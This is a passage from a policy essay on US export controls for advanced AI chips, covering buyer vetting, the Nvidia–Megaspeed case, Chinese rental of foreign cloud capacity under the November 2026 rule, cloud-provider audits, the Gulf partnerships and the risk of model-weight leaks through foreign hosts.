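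Nominees can defeat both tests, and a listed firm can cut its stake to 49%. BIS anticipated this in 2025 by telling sellers to treat a significant minority stake as a red flag. The November rule may create another opening. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries but excludes qualifying buyers with an American parent if the exporter reports the sale. A smuggler who secretly controlled a small American company could try to use that exclusion.

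### Who pays for vetting

The seller pays for vetting and loses the sale if the customer fails the check. The staff time costs little compared with the lost profit. Suppose a distributor would earn $5 million on a $50 million order, and the penalty for an illegal sale is the statutory maximum of twice the order's value, or $100 million. Whether refusing a suspicious order makes financial sense depends on how likely the authorities are to discover a diversion and hold the distributor responsible.

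| Chance that a diversion leads to a penalty for the seller | How likely diversion must be before refusing pays |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 10% |

If the chance of a penalty were 10%, a distributor interested only in money would ship an order that it thought 40% likely to end up in China. Penalties are usually well below the maximum, which makes shipping more attractive. The risks of prison, a ruined reputation and the loss of export privileges discourage it, though they may matter less to a salesperson hoping for this quarter's commission.

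Careful vetting can also increase the seller's legal risk, because a seller that finds something troubling then has "knowledge" and must act on it. BIS bans self-blinding, but it is much harder to prove that a company chose not to look closely.

Vetting should work better when chips are scarce, because a seller that turns away a suspicious buyer can sell the same servers to someone else. Refusing only delays the sale, so a seller that ignores warning signs during a shortage is harder to excuse.

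### Nvidia and Megaspeed

Megaspeed, Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, is the most closely examined case of a chip seller's vetting. It was called 7Road International until March 2023, according to the Reuters timeline in BNN Bloomberg's *How Nvidia's Jensen Huang got entangled* (2026). A seller would have had to trace that history to find the company's Chinese origins.

The Commerce and Justice Departments say that in May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request*). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sales list the following month. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia staff had visited Megaspeed's data centres in Malaysia and found nothing to support the claims of diversion, but that Megaspeed seemed unwilling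 to let them inspect some boxes, and an Nvidia lawyer stopped the shipments (Prokerala's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*, 2026). Huang said he learned of this later and did not know when Nvidia had told the Commerce Department.

On that account the vetting worked, since Nvidia gave up a very large customer over reluctance to open a box, which is a clear warning sign. But Megaspeed had been buying for about two years by then. The government's request also came before Nvidia stopped selling, so it is impossible to tell whether Nvidia would have stopped without it.

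The cut-off may also have failed to keep Nvidia chips from Megaspeed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware after June 2025. This does not prove that Nvidia broke its own ban, because the servers could have been in the supply chain already or come from other companies. If other companies supplied them, a customer that Nvidia had rejected could still buy its chips from firms further down the chain.

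According to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026), US officials had reportedly found gaps in Nvidia's due diligence as of early October 2026. That was a press account of officials' views, not a ruling by BIS or a court. Huang responds in his written testimony that Nvidia has a global team that evaluates sales, conducts due diligence and identifies red flags.

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's CEO on 12 November after reports of an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials reportedly suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. The New York Times reported that he had also had an affair with an Nvidia executive who answered to him, a claim the Associated Press could not independently confirm at the time (*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns after his affair raises national security concerns* (2026)). He later told senators that he had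 been unfaithful to his wife but had never given Alice Huang sensitive information and had not believed she was a spy.

Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang on 23 November, days after its chair had said it did not intend to (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). Nvidia said the board was satisfied with his candour and, after hearing from senior US officials, confident that his return posed no national security risk. According to Mollman and Feldman (2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), President Trump called Huang twice while he was out of the job, and Vice President Vance offered to make officials available to reassure the board. A committee of independent directors is still investigating.

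None of this shows that the relationship affected a sale. But compliance staff who ultimately answer to the chief executive may hesitate to turn away a customer the chief executive knows socially. Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer, who reports to a board committee, and given another committee of independent directors oversight of export controls. This should make it easier to refuse such a customer. It would do less to prevent a failure like the one alleged in Taiwan, where a local manager vouched for a site that could not run the servers.

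The government's own conduct is also in dispute. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises a New York Times report making that allegation, and unnamed insiders alleged to CBS News that cases had "died inside Commerce" (*Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate committee on 17 December, and the committee has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear. The authorities have confirmed that the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed (Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*, 2026). Megaspeed says it cooperated with inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its chips and review its compliance (CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*,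 2026).

Some accusations against Nvidia go beyond the evidence. A House committee said that Nvidia sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to China's military (Appel 2026, *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*). That is roughly the number BIS approved for Nvidia and AMD together, and BIS says very few had shipped by July. At the Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Huang had "repeatedly lied" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said "It was not a lie" when challenged over Nvidia's earlier statements that it had found no diversion (Mollman).

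*Why Nvidia Had to Know Who Was Buying Its Chips* (Geraghty, 2026) argues that American companies must question customers, verify the answers and refuse suspicious sales. That is true once a red flag appears, but the rules require less before then. A legal case against Nvidia would therefore depend on which warning signs its staff saw, and when. On 6 December Attorney General Todd Blanche said that the Justice Department had no evidence Nvidia was violating the law (Compliance Week, *Blanche defends Nvidia compliance program, blames third parties for chip diversion*, 2026). Nvidia is not a defendant in the Super Micro case, which prosecutors expanded two days later.

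### Does vetting stop anyone?

Sellers do refuse orders, but Karni and Gary Lam both ordered through someone else after being refused, and Super Micro staff allegedly got their compliance team's holds lifted. Diversion cases that began with a seller's report to the government are also hard to find, and neither the Karni nor the Mayrow case began that way.

This record probably makes vetting look worse than it is. A buyer who gives up after a refusal leaves nothing for prosecutors to find, so the known cases are mostly ones where vetting failed. Lam's higher prices for indirect routes and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that refusals and audits also cost smugglers money.

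Anti-money-laundering rules offer a comparison, since they have required banks to identify customers and report suspicious transactions for decades. International standards also call for firms that set up companies to identify their clients, but many do not. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries. In 48% of the replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents. A chip smuggler would use this kind of firm to set up a front company.

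Banks with large compliance departments fail as well. In October 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said it had left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over six years, and that some employees had helped launderers open and keep accounts. Banks have an easier job than chip sellers in one respect, because a bank can watch an account for years, while a distributor may see a customer only once.

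### Making sellers look harder

Avellar and Grunewald propose auditing exporters' vetting files. Each exporter would upload a file on every customer that bought more than a set number of chips in 12 months. BIS software would compare the uploads with licences and shipping records to find customers without a file, and officers would review the riskiest. Chip factories already do something similar when they send BIS quarterly reports with vetting information on some of the chip designers they work for.

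The researchers acknowledge that exporters would have a reason not to report customers who cross the threshold, though the comparison with shipping records should catch some of these omissions. A smuggler could also split an order among several front companies, keeping each just below the threshold. A complete file shows an auditor that the seller followed the procedure, but the customer may still be lying.

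BIS has too few staff to do the audits itself. *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* (Aarne and Grunewald, March 2026) proposes that BIS accredit private auditors to do them, but no accreditation system exists yet. One objection is that auditors who want to be hired again will try to please their clients. Super Micro's customer, for example, allegedly had help from a "friendly" auditor.

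*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good evidence on this problem from a two-year pollution-control experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were typically higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. Those auditors reported far more honestly, and their factories cut pollution. Export auditing could use the same three measures. But a check of a company's hidden owners is harder to repeat than a chimney measurement, and a smuggler is trying to deceive the auditor as well as the government.

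Rewards for whistleblowers would encourage people to report what they already know and the vetting file leaves out. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025, would pay them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. On a $100 million fine that is $10 million to $30 million, comparable with the $21.2 million that one fugitive in the Taiwanese case allegedly received. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in American health care, where informants can claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% in other industries. Other differences between health care and those industries may explain part of this gap.

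Rewards for informants work best against companies that can pay a fine. An employee of a shell company in Kuala Lumpur might earn nothing for exposing a major scheme unless rewards came from a general fund. Informants also need protection because they risk losing their jobs, as Frits Veerman did after reporting A. Q. Khan. Large rewards would also bring BIS many weak tips, and it already struggles to follow up on its own failed inspections.

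The most direct change would be to make chip designers and server builders liable when a distributor or reseller diverts their products, even if the designers and builders did not know. In the distributor's calculation above, raising the chance of a penalty from 10% to 25% makes refusing an order more profitable than filling it once diversion is 20% likely, instead of 50%. Designers and builders would face the same kind of choice, which would give them a strong reason to drop careless distributors and insist on seeing who buys from the resellers.

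They might also stop selling to small customers, or to whole countries, because checking each buyer would cost more than the business was worth. Banks have often reacted this way to money-laundering rules, closing the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms they could not cheaply vet. A possible compromise is the approach in Britain's bribery law, which makes a company liable for bribes that people acting for it pay to win business, unless it can show that it had adequate procedures to prevent them. Under a similar rule for chips, Nvidia could still sell through resellers, but after a diversion it would have to prove that its vetting had been good enough.

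## What changes when a partner rents out computing power?

A seller that vets a data centre learns who will own the chips but much less about who will use them, because the data centre can rent the same chips to a different customer every week. Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could usually rent one in another country without breaking American law, so it had less need for smugglers.

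The Wall Street Journal described one such rental in June 2025. That March, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia, each with a suitcase of 15 hard drives full of training data. They carried the data because sending it over the internet could have taken months. Their employer, a Chinese AI developer, had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre. At eight chips a server, that is about 2,400 chips, more than the front company bought in the hypothetical sale. The engineers planned to train a model on the rented servers and take the model back to China.

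The developer had previously rented through a subsidiary in Singapore. When Nvidia and its vendors began to check customers more closely, the data centre asked the developer to use a Malaysian company, so the developer registered one with three Malaysian citizens as directors. It hid behind this front company even though the rental was probably legal. Suppliers can refuse customers they could legally serve, and some would have refused this one.

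Renting is also much cheaper for a single project. At the marked-up price of $45,000 to $60,000 per chip, 2,000 smuggled chips would cost $90 million to $120 million. Renting the same number for 90 days would cost about $8.6 million, assuming a rate of $2 per chip-hour. The customer does not risk having the chips seized, and the data centre repairs them.

### Why renting was legal

Export controls apply to goods, software and technology that change hands, but renting out computing power leaves the chips where they are. In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the American law firm Wiley explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, when few people expected anyone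 to train models of military value on rented computers.

US export controls did limit these rentals. Since 17 November 2023, BIS had required licences for chips going to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries (*BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements*, 2026), so a Chinese company had to rent from an owner based elsewhere. In May 2025, BIS also warned that suppliers might need a licence if they knew that a cloud company would use their chips to train models for Chinese military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

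BIS now takes a stricter view of some past rentals. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of earlier deployments "significant but contestable". The 2023 requirement covers chips sent abroad "for" a Chinese-headquartered company. If a Malaysian operator bought 2,000 chips to fill one Chinese customer's order, lawyers could argue either way about whether the chips were "for" that customer.

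### How much do Chinese companies rent?

There seems to be no reliable total. Cloud companies rarely name their customers, and rented chips do not appear in Chinese customs records. Press reports give the size of some individual deals.

| Customer and place | Reported size | Approximate H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Unnamed Chinese developer, Malaysia (Wall Street Journal, June 2025) | 300 servers | 2,400, if they held H100s |
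| INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, in Indonesia (Wall Street Journal, November 2025) | 2,300 Blackwell chips | 5,800 |
| ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, in Malaysia (Wall Street Journal, March 2026) | 36,000 B200 chips, planned | 90,000 |

The computing power in the ByteDance plan alone equals about a seventh of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. ByteDance may have wanted much more. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had budgeted about $6.8 billion for AI computing outside China that year, more than the $5.5 billion it planned to spend on chips at home. ByteDance disputed the report.

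SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the November rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At $2 per chip-hour, that sum would rent about 240,000 H100s for three years. Some of the business may only be delayed, and some of the customers may not be Chinese, so the figure is a rough guide to the size of the market.

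SemiAnalysis also estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reached China itself. At 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, 1.5 gigawatts would run 1.2 million H100s, which is towards the top of Epoch's range for smuggling. Both estimates suggest that renting added to smuggling rather than replacing it. A company still has reasons to own chips if it wants to keep its data at home or fears suddenly losing access.

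### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if the sender has "knowledge" that the centre will provide a significant volume of computing power to certain companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Iran, North Korea and more than a dozen others, though China is plainly the main concern. AIAIAI.FYI describes the rule as treating remote access as an export, but the text controls the chips that make the rental possible, not the rental itself. The bureau announced the rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on the 19th.

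The rule has a second licence requirement, based on the country where the chips are going.

| | Data-centre control | Five-country control |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Foreign data centres anywhere | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What triggers it | Knowledge that a barred company will get more than 12 million units of processing performance | Any shipment of covered chips to or within the country |
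| Main exception | Commercial recommender systems | Buyers with a US headquarters or parent, if the exporter reports the sale |
| Transition | Providers already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence | Qualifying shipments already on their way can finish by 21 December 2026 |

The 12 million units are the sum of the processing performance scores that BIS uses for single chips. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H200s, or 95 eight-chip servers. For the newer B200, the limit is a little over 300 chips. The unnamed developer's 300 servers in Malaysia would have been about three times the limit.

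A careful customer can still do serious work below the limit. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on a version of the H100 made for China. A company running 760 similar chips continuously could do the same amount of computing in about five months, although V3 is now an old model and the figure leaves out failed experiments.

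The rule imposes duties on operators as well as exporters. If a data centre received its chips for a permitted use and later starts renting a Chinese company more computing power than the limit allows, its owner or operator must get a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale. A foreign server builder also cannot avoid the rule by putting a few controlled chips into a machine made mostly of other parts, because the usual allowance for small amounts of US content does not apply.

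For existing services, the threatened penalty is less direct. The Bureau of Industry and Security says a provider that keeps operating without a licence after 90 days will "face future export restrictions". Like revoking a licence, this matters mainly to a company that plans to buy more chips.

BIS will consider applications case by case, but in January 2026 it kept its presumption of refusal for chips going to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese company may therefore now have a better chance of renting chips in Malaysia than of owning them there.

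### Exceptions

The exemption for commercial recommender systems covers software that chooses which products or videos to show someone. BIS reasons that this work does not pose the same threat to national security. Without the exemption, the rule could have disrupted shopping and video services used by people with no connection to Chinese AI research.

A chip that ranks videos can also train a language model. Suppose ByteDance rents 5,000 chips for TikTok's recommendations and the system needs only 3,000 of them at night. The company could use the other 2,000 for something else without changing its contract or its bill. The provider would have to monitor what ByteDance's software was doing to notice, and cloud companies usually promise not to do that.

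The exception for American buyers covers only the five-country requirement. Microsoft, for example, could bring chips into Malaysia without a licence but would still need one before using them to rent a Chinese company more computing power than the limit allows. In return for the exemption, companies must file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). These should give BIS a better record of where new chips are going than it has had before.

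The rule also leaves a gap in the United States. It applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An American company that installs a chip in Virginia does none of these things, so the rule does not seem to stop a Chinese company from renting that chip. Large American cloud companies probably vet such customers better than a small Malaysian one would, but the law gives them less reason to.

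The rest of the rule leaves chip factories and packaging firms fewer ways to show that an advanced chip is not restricted when its designer comes from a country that needs a licence. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

### Reactions and doubts

Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement, but BIS will have to enforce it. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Days earlier, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department answer its critics, who were asking about Megaspeed.

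Commerce used a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual public consultation, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. Companies can still comment until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises them to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up chips at different sites.

*Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia responded quickly, warning customers that serving Chinese clients could now expose them to legal action. Such a warning may have more effect than an inspection, because a cloud company that depends on Nvidia for its next order will not want to cause it trouble. The warning also gives the company "knowledge" of the rule, though it doesn't tell the company who its clients are.

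Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) criticizes BIS for giving no country-by-country evidence for its choice of the five countries and no measure of success. The first criticism is a little unfair, since Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia all appear in recent smuggling cases. The second is harder to answer. If known rentals by Chinese customers fell by half in 2027, BIS would struggle to tell whether those customers had stopped renting abroad or had found better front companies. The government threatens import restrictions and tougher export rules for countries that tolerate evasion, but using them would punish partners whose help it needs for inspections.

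Chinese developers may also adapt without breaking the rule. SemiAnalysis expects some to train models in China and run them on chips abroad. Running a model for users (inference) is easier to spread among small data centres than training, because each request can go to a different site. Moving inference abroad frees chips in China for training, so a limit that mainly restricts large training runs could leave Chinese companies with more training capacity than it appears to.

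### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress had been working on a different approach. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the 2018 law to let BIS control access to a chip over a network the same way it controls shipments of the chip. The House passed one version in September 2024, which lapsed at the end of that Congress, and another in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. The Senate has apparently not yet passed the bill.

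The bill would still help in two ways, even though BIS has now acted without it. BIS currently regulates an existing data centre by treating a new kind of customer as a change in the chips' end use, and a company facing a large fine could challenge that interpretation in court. The bill would give BIS explicit authority over access to the chips. It would also let BIS write rules for chips inside the United States, where nothing has been exported.

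The bill would not tell BIS who is using a chip. For that, someone has to examine the provider's records.

### How to audit a cloud provider

An auditor can estimate how much computing a customer has done from four numbers:

operations = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the most operations a chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that speed it actually achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly an H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, and achieves 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is 7.776 million seconds, so:

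10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵

That is somewhat more than Epoch AI's estimate for training GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023. The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its bills and can look up the peak speed, but utilisation is uncertain. The total would be 2.3 × 10²⁵ at 30% utilisation and 3.9 × 10²⁵ at 50%, so the estimate is still accurate enough to tell a large training run from a small one.

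The calculation relies on the provider's records, and a dishonest provider could leave a customer out. An auditor could look for missing customers like this:

1. Count the chips. Suppose a data hall has 4,000, which over 90 days makes 8.64 million chip-hours available.
2. Add up the chip-hours on customers' invoices, say 6.5 million.
3. Subtract the time when chips were idle or under repair, say 1 million. This leaves 1.14 million chip-hours unexplained, equal to 528 chips running the whole time.
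4. Compare the idle time with the electricity meter. The hall's servers would draw about 5 megawatts when busy, and chips that are really idle draw much less.
5. Trace the largest customers to their ultimate parents, and add together those with the same owner.

Most of this can happen without reading a customer's data or code. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for using cloud companies as record keepers and verifiers. The last step is the weakest because it depends on the same ownership records that a front company falsifies.

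### Splitting the work

The customer might expect an audit and divide the 90-day job equally among several providers. The table compares a hypothetical limit of 10²⁵ operations per provider with BIS's limit on capacity at each site. It assumes that the chips score the same as an H200 and that all the providers work at once.

| Number of providers | Operations at each | Chips at each | Below 10²⁵ operations? | Below BIS's 12 million units? |
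|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ | 10,000 | No | No |
| 4 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 2,500 | Yes | No |
| 14 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 714 | Yes | Yes |

If the job is split among four providers, each provider's share falls under the first limit, although the total has not changed. Even if every provider kept perfect records and reported honestly, none would have anything to report.

The customer could also use the four providers in turn. It would rent 10,000 chips from the first for 22 and a half days, save the partly trained model in a file called a checkpoint, and continue training on the second provider's chips. For a very large model, the checkpoint takes up several terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Switching providers would evade a limit on total operations but not BIS's limit on capacity, which 10,000 chips far exceed from the first day. Measuring capacity is therefore a good choice.

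To stay under BIS's limit, the customer must use many sites at the same time. This is technically harder because chips exchange updates constantly in ordinary training, and long distances between them slow the training down. Researchers are reducing this problem. In *DiLoCo* (2023), Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained small language models on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with similar results. Other work doesn't require the sites to communicate at all. For example, a developer can use 14 separate sites to test 14 versions of a model or to generate training data for the next model.

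BIS anticipated some of this by counting "linked data centres" together. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. An operator with three connected buildings in Johor therefore cannot count each one separately. But 14 unrelated operators that share a customer may not know about each other, and the rule depends on what a party knows. It is also not obvious that their data centres count as linked just because the customer's software connects them.

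If a customer split a job among 14 providers, only someone who can see several providers' records would notice. Providers could report each customer's chip-hours to BIS, which would add them up, much as Avellar and Grunewald propose for chip purchases. To catch a job split this way, the reporting threshold would need to be low, perhaps 100 chips, so the reports would also cover many ordinary businesses. A customer could still hide behind 14 front companies, but running 14, each with its own bank account and plausible business, is more work than running one.

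### The Gulf partnerships

The largest planned concentrations of American chips in partner countries are in the Gulf, where it matters even more who uses the chips because the sites are so big. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is central to the UAE's plans. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, chairman of the House Select Committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to consider restricting exports to G42 because of its alleged links to Huawei and other Chinese companies. G42 denied having ties to China's government or military.

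Three months later Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The companies signed an assurance agreement they had developed with the American and Emirati governments. Smith told Reuters that Microsoft could seek damages through arbitration in London if G42 broke its commitments. In November 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had received licences to ship chips equivalent to 81,900 of Nvidia's older A100s to the UAE, about 60,400 of them under the Trump administration.

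In May 2025 the two governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. Five gigawatts could power 4 million H100s, assuming 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server and ignoring cooling. OpenAI, Oracle and others are involved in the first gigawatt. Saudi Arabia has a similar ambition for Humain, an AI company owned by its sovereign wealth fund.

| Project | Main public commitments | Who is in a position to check |
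|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42 | A binding assurance agreement that includes security and customer screening | Microsoft, and the two governments |
| Abu Dhabi campus | American companies run data centres and cloud services; the UAE aligns its security rules with Washington's | The American operators, and BIS through its licences |
| Humain | Security and reporting requirements attached to its chip licence | BIS, from Humain's reports and any visits |

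The public commitments are mostly general. Neither Microsoft nor G42 appears to have published the full assurance agreement, and Commerce did not spell out its security and reporting requirements when it approved chips for G42 and Humain. An outsider cannot tell how often anyone inspects the sites, whether BIS sees a list of users, or what would count as a breach.

G42 says it meets the American requirements through its Regulated Technology Environment, a set of security and compliance controls for the chips. This could work well, but G42 runs the controls itself, and Microsoft, which acts as a check on G42, is also an investor in it. Similarly, the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their own auditors. An independent auditor reporting to BIS would be more convincing, especially if it could see how many chip-hours each customer used.

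In May 2025, Senator Chuck Schumer objected that nobody had explained how the Emiratis and Saudis would prevent China from getting the chips. Others questioned the motives for the deal. In September, The New York Times reported that a firm chaired by Sheikh Tahnoon had put $2 billion through a cryptocurrency company belonging to the Trump and Witkoff families during the chip talks. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was offered in exchange for the other.

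Counting the server racks in a data centre can help detect smuggling, but it would not reveal a Chinese company using them through a subsidiary in Dubai. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, responded to fears of smuggling by saying that a modern rack weighs about two tons, so an inspector could visit and count them. He was right about theft, because a large, well-known campus run by American companies is a hard place to steal chips from and much easier to inspect than a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur.

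The most valuable commitment in the Gulf deals is therefore to have American companies operate the cloud services, because the operator controls the accounts and can close one the same day. This commitment covers fewer of the chips that G42 and Humain buy for themselves. For those chips, BIS depends on the licence terms. The November rule restored earlier licence requirements for a group of countries that includes the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and the exception for American buyers does not apply there, so even Microsoft needs permission for its next shipment. BIS could require a quarterly list of the largest users and their owners as a condition of that permission.

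## Could model weights leak through a foreign partner?

A data centre can run a model only if it holds the weights, so a developer that serves customers from the new Gulf campuses has to put copies there. Anyone who copied the weights could keep the model without taking a server. There seems to be no publicly known case of a barred user obtaining a closed frontier model's weights through a foreign partner. That is only mildly reassuring, because a copied file leaves much less evidence than a missing server.

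### Where the weights sit

The risk depends mostly on who runs the machines and who holds the key that decrypts the file.

| Where the weights sit | Example | Who runs the machines | Who can unlock the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | A company abroad using ChatGPT directly | The developer, often on rented hardware | The developer |
| A cloud company's foreign region | Claude on Amazon's Bedrock service | Amazon | Amazon |
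| A partner's data centre | OpenAI models on SAP's Delos Cloud in Germany, announced in 2025 | The partner | Depends on the contract |
| A sealed machine on the customer's premises | Google's Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud | The customer or a contractor | The machine's protected hardware, if the design works |

The first arrangement is the safest because only the model's answers go abroad. In the second, the developer has to trust the cloud company. According to Amazon's documentation for Bedrock, Amazon staff run the accounts that hold each model in each region, and the model's developer has no access to them. Anthropic can therefore sell Claude through a foreign Amazon region without controlling the copy that answers the customer.

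In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced the German service, which is for public bodies that want a German operator. Delos, an SAP subsidiary, runs it on Microsoft's technology, so at least three companies have some part in protecting the weights.

In August 2025, Google began general sales of Gemini on machines that can run with no internet connection. Singapore government agencies were among the early customers. A machine kept offline is hard to attack from outside, but Google also has no live connection it could use to detect tampering.

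### Why a file is harder to guard than a chip

A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has a weight file of one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. Sending that file takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit a second and about nine days at 10 megabits a second, which is slower than many home connections.

| Connection speed | Half a terabyte | One terabyte | Two terabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
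| 10 gigabits a second | 7 minutes | 13 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 1.1 hours | 2.2 hours | 4.4 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 4.6 days | 9.3 days | 18.5 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 46 days | 93 days | 185 days |

The first column matters because engineers routinely shrink models by storing each number in fewer bits. At half a byte per parameter, the same model fits on one portable drive, takes half as long to steal, and usually loses only a little quality.

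Copying model weights leaves the original file in place, so a count finds nothing missing. The file's digital fingerprint would match the developer's whether or not someone had made a copy.

Losses also add up differently. A smuggler who empties one of 20 equal data centres gets a twentieth of the chips, while a thief who copies the weights at one of the 20 gets the whole model. If each site had a 1% chance of a leak each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak in three years would be:

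1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45%

With five sites it would be 14%. The 1% is invented, but the risk rises with each site, so a developer should think hard before adding another host, even a careful one.

Stealing the weights also saves the thief most of the cost of training. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours at the speed and utilisation assumed earlier for auditing a cloud provider, and would cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour. Two eight-chip H100 servers have enough memory to run the finished trillion-parameter model. The advantage would fade because the thief would still lack the developer's training methods and its next model.

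### Leaks by authorised recipients

Two well-known leaks of less capable models began with people who had permission to use them. In one case, Meta offered its LLaMA models in February 2023 to researchers who applied for access and accepted a non-commercial licence. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely for Meta to recall them.

The second leak more closely resembles one through a foreign partner. In January 2024 an unfamiliar model called "miqu" appeared online. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said it was a compressed version of an old Mistral model, leaked by an employee of an early customer. The copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a leak.

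Neither model was at the frontier, and Meta had shared LLaMA fairly freely. Still, both leaks happened despite vetting and licence terms, which shows that these safeguards can fail. The leaks became known only because someone published the weights. A laboratory that obtained a closed model would have good reason to keep it secret, and a watermark helps only if the developer can examine the copy.

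### Locking the file inside the chip

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. To run the model at a useful speed, however, the chips need the decrypted numbers, and at that point an administrator with control of the server might be able to read them from memory. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. A typical design works as follows:

1. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a server it controls.
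2. When the partner's machine starts, its processors record which firmware and software they have loaded, and sign the record with keys built into the hardware. Engineers call this attestation.
3. The developer's server compares the record with a list of approved configurations.
4. If they match, it sends the decryption key through an encrypted connection to a protected area of the machine.
5. The chips decrypt the weights inside that area, where the operating system and the partner's administrators should be unable to read them.

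Nvidia has offered confidential computing since the H100, and Google says the feature protects Gemini on customers' premises. It protects the developer much better than a promise from the partner does, but it is weakest against someone who can open the machine.

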